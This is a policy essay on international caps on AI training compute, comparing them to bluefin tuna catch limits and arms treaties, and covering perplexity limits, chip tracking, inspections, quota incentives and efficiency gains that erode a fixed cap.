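Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal names no initial limit, inspector or penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh criticism of a first proposal, but even the bluefin catch limits that fleets ignored specified a number and had a compliance committee.

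Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss because it reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports two further concerns from Kaplan's post. Developers under a limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and they could meanwhile work on better ways to train models.

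Lorica also notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability despite having about the same loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses models that anyone can download to estimate how fast capability improves when perplexity stays the same. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because developers would work harder on improvements the limit doesn't cover.

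Developers could also game a perplexity limit, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to every word with a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might get through. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because governments and companies could improve a flawed standard once it existed.

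### The case for expecting loose limits

A sceptic would expect the parties that profit most from computing power to set the cap too high and hide some of their chips. ICCAT's members set bluefin catch limits too high and their fleets hid some of their catch, despite a warning that the stock might collapse. The parties to a compute cap would have more at stake than a fishing season. They would also depend on AI companies for much of the data and expertise, as commissions depend on fishing countries for catch reports.

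The voting rules in the MIRI draft strengthen this case. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto proposals from the technical staff. In fisheries, a veto does the most harm when scientists advise a lower limit, because the old limit stays in force. The advised limit on computing power would probably fall every year, since better methods keep reducing the operations needed for a dangerous model. The head of the technical staff could lower the threshold in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep it there.

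A government that wanted a higher cap could ask for another year of study, as delegates did over bluefin, without having to show that the higher cap was safe.

### The case that limits can work

The same fishery's record a few years later supports a more optimistic view. None of scientific advice, checks on catches or the threat of a trade ban had been enough alone, but once all three pushed toward smaller catches, ICCAT's members cut the limit, and by their scientists' estimates the catch fell by about four-fifths from 2007 to 2010.

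Some of the pressure for limits on AI already comes from inside the industry, whereas fishing companies seldom ask governments to restrict their own catch. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had asked the American government in July to help plan a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

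The supply of chips is easier to control than the supply of fish. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Japan's position as the main buyer of bluefin gave outsiders some leverage over fleets, but chip suppliers can be checked before their chips reach users.

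Public support for limits in general is still weaker evidence than acceptance of a particular limit. In fisheries, delegates who agreed that conservation was needed often then fought over the tonnage.

### The case that the comparison misleads

A country that cuts its catch can expect a larger one later because the remaining fish breed. Cutting computing power does not increase the later supply, but it gives the country time for safety research and a lower risk of disaster. One country's use of chips also does not leave fewer operations for others, whereas catching fish leaves fewer for other countries.

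A fishery can also survive a lot of cheating. Eastern bluefin recovered even though police estimated that smugglers were still moving thousands of tonnes a year. Scher and colleagues argue that anyone escaping the AI limits they propose "cannot be allowed to happen even once", because a single hidden project might build a system that nobody could control. If they are right, a cap on computing power that worked as well as the best fisheries agreements could still fail.

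On this view, arms control is the better guide. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required rival powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and a 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Both limited the military strength of a few states that distrusted one another.

The critics of the comparison are right about the harm from exceeding a limit, but their argument about bargaining is less convincing. A country that holds back its own AI bears the whole loss, while every country shares the reduction in risk. The same incentive leads fishing countries to overfish.

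### Safe levels, parties and rivals

Fisheries scientists can estimate maximum sustainable yield, although often badly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers cannot confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scientists advising on a compute cap would therefore be making a cautious guess. Delegates to fisheries commissions have tended to treat the top of a scientific range as safe, and a range that spans a factor of a thousand would give delegates far more room to set a high limit.

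A cap on the largest training runs would have the advantage of involving few parties at first. It could begin with two governments, whereas ICCAT had 46 members in 2008. Pacific bluefin recovered under an agreement among the few countries that catch most of it. But a small number of parties is not enough, since Canada controlled most of the northern cod fishery and still overfished it. The number would not stay small, either. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

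The gains from cheating could also be much larger than in fisheries. A boat owner who hides part of a catch earns some extra money, while a government that secretly trained a much stronger model might gain a military and economic advantage over its main rival. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With a lead that short, each side would have reason to fear even a brief violation. Canada and the European Union settled their turbot dispute within weeks by trading fish for stricter inspections, but it is hard to think of a similar trade that would compensate a great power for falling behind. Rivals might still accept a cap if they feared losing control of AI more than they feared each other.

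An overshoot in chips is easy to reverse because their owners can switch them off, but an overshoot in models may be hard to reverse. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban, and their developers had published many of them. According to the draft, nobody can stop people from using those copies, so it would limit only further training. Northern cod could recover, although commercial fishing took 32 years to resume. Cutting a limit in gradual steps is therefore riskier for AI than for a fishery, where it can be reasonable.

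### Finding the chips and checking their use

Large data centers are much easier to find than fishing boats because they stay in one place, use a lot of electricity and need large cooling systems, but smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each group of chips would need to reach the lowest and highest proposed bans. The times are for chips that use a faster, less precise number format and run at half their top speed, as Scher and colleagues assume.

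| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Power | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
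| 100,000 | 100 MW | A site that is hard to hide | 3 hours | 117 days |

Stricter caps are harder to enforce. A government could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ in under two weeks with 1,000 chips in an unremarkable building, but exceeding a cap of 10²⁷ in a reasonable time would require a site that satellites would probably find.

These detection limits are rough. One computer program for finding data centers in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government could make their work harder by hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if someone worked to conceal them.

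Sales records help fill the gap. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be better than most commissions' records of boats, but a million chips could fill many hidden sites.

Locating a chip does not reveal what it is calculating, just as a satellite tracker shows where a boat is but not what it has caught. The proposals would therefore put inspectors and cameras inside data centers. Inspectors would measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of declared training runs to check whether the results matched. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off. This is closer to putting an observer on every boat than to the 5 percent observer coverage of most tuna longliners.

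Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system is technically sufficient for chips that inspectors already know about. They do not examine whether governments would let foreign inspectors in, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. In fisheries, those questions have often mattered more than the equipment. ICCAT's members, for example, have discussed a general boarding scheme for years without adopting one.

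### A rush to build before the cut-off

A ban on large training runs applies equally to everyone, so governments would not have to set national quotas. They would need quotas to limit the world's total computing power, and the obvious basis is how much computing power each country already has.

Suppose three countries hold 20 million chips. They agree to cap the world total at that number and to share it according to how many chips each holds a year from now.

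| Before the cut-off | Chips held by A, B and C (millions) | Later quotas of A, B and C (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adds chips | 12, 6, 2 | 12.0, 6.0, 2.0 |
| B doubles its stock | 12, 12, 2 | 9.2, 9.2, 1.5 |
| A and B both double | 24, 12, 2 | 12.6, 6.3, 1.1 |

If A and B both rush to build, they end up almost where they started, and C loses nearly half its quota. The world also ends up with 38 million chips and a cap of 20 million. Owners of the 18 million chips above the cap would have a strong reason to lobby for a higher one, as owners of idle boats do when a catch limit falls.

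If no one else built more, each extra million chips would raise B's quota by roughly 700,000 and C's by 900,000. This incentive to build is stronger than in a fishery that divides quotas by past catch, because a chip bought early can keep working for years. Basing quotas on the chips each country had at a past cut-off date would remove the incentive, as it does in a fishery, but it would favour the United States and China and leave little for countries that have yet to build data centers. Developing coastal states object to the use of catch history for the same reason.

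Christoph instead proposes auctioning permits under a cap and charging more for riskier uses. The revenue could pay for AI infrastructure and auditors in emerging economies. An auction would not reward past use, although the richest buyers could still take most of the permits. Poorer countries would get money instead of computing power, rather like the bluefin newcomers that handed their small quotas to established fleets.

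### A fixed cap that loosens every year

A compute cap limits what developers put into training, not what they get out. In fisheries, the equivalent is a limit on fishing days, which weakens as boats improve. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a cap of C operations allows as much after t years as this many operations would have allowed at the start:

effective cap = C × gᵗ

If efficiency doubles every year, the same cap allows eight times as much after three years. Scher and colleagues use a faster estimate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year.

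| Years after the agreement | Effective size of the cap if efficiency doubles yearly | If it triples yearly | Cap needed to stand still if it triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

A fishing fleet that improves by 3 percent a year gains about a third in ten years. AI developers improving threefold each year would make the same gain in just over three months.

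Even that rate may be out of date. Larsen and colleagues point out that OpenAI's loss figures show a marked acceleration over the past year. Larger training runs may explain some of it, but the METR commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks efficiency gains explain a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research.

Governments could agree in advance to lower the cap by a formula, as ICCAT's members did for bluefin catches. The simplest rule would divide the cap each year by the measured gain in efficiency. If efficiency tripled every year, the cap would fall by 67 percent a year. The bluefin rule allows a cut of at most 35 percent every three years. If cuts to a compute cap were limited in the same way, developers could use almost 18 times as much computing power after three years, adjusted for efficiency, as they could at the start. Someone would also have to measure the gain, and developers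 would have the same reason to conceal a better method that crews have to under-report a catch.

A falling cap eventually becomes impossible to enforce. At the threefold rate, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to drop to 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can complete a run of that size in about a week. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors would check that larger permitted runs used only approved methods, and governments would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills.

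ICCAT did something similar on a small scale when it banned spotter planes. But a better training method is harder for inspectors to detect than a plane, because a researcher can keep it on a laptop or remember it. If governments limited training but not research, unused improvements would pile up, and a developer that broke the cap or waited for it to end could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. They think a limit could still be useful, because the delay could give people time to prepare, but they also want limits on research.
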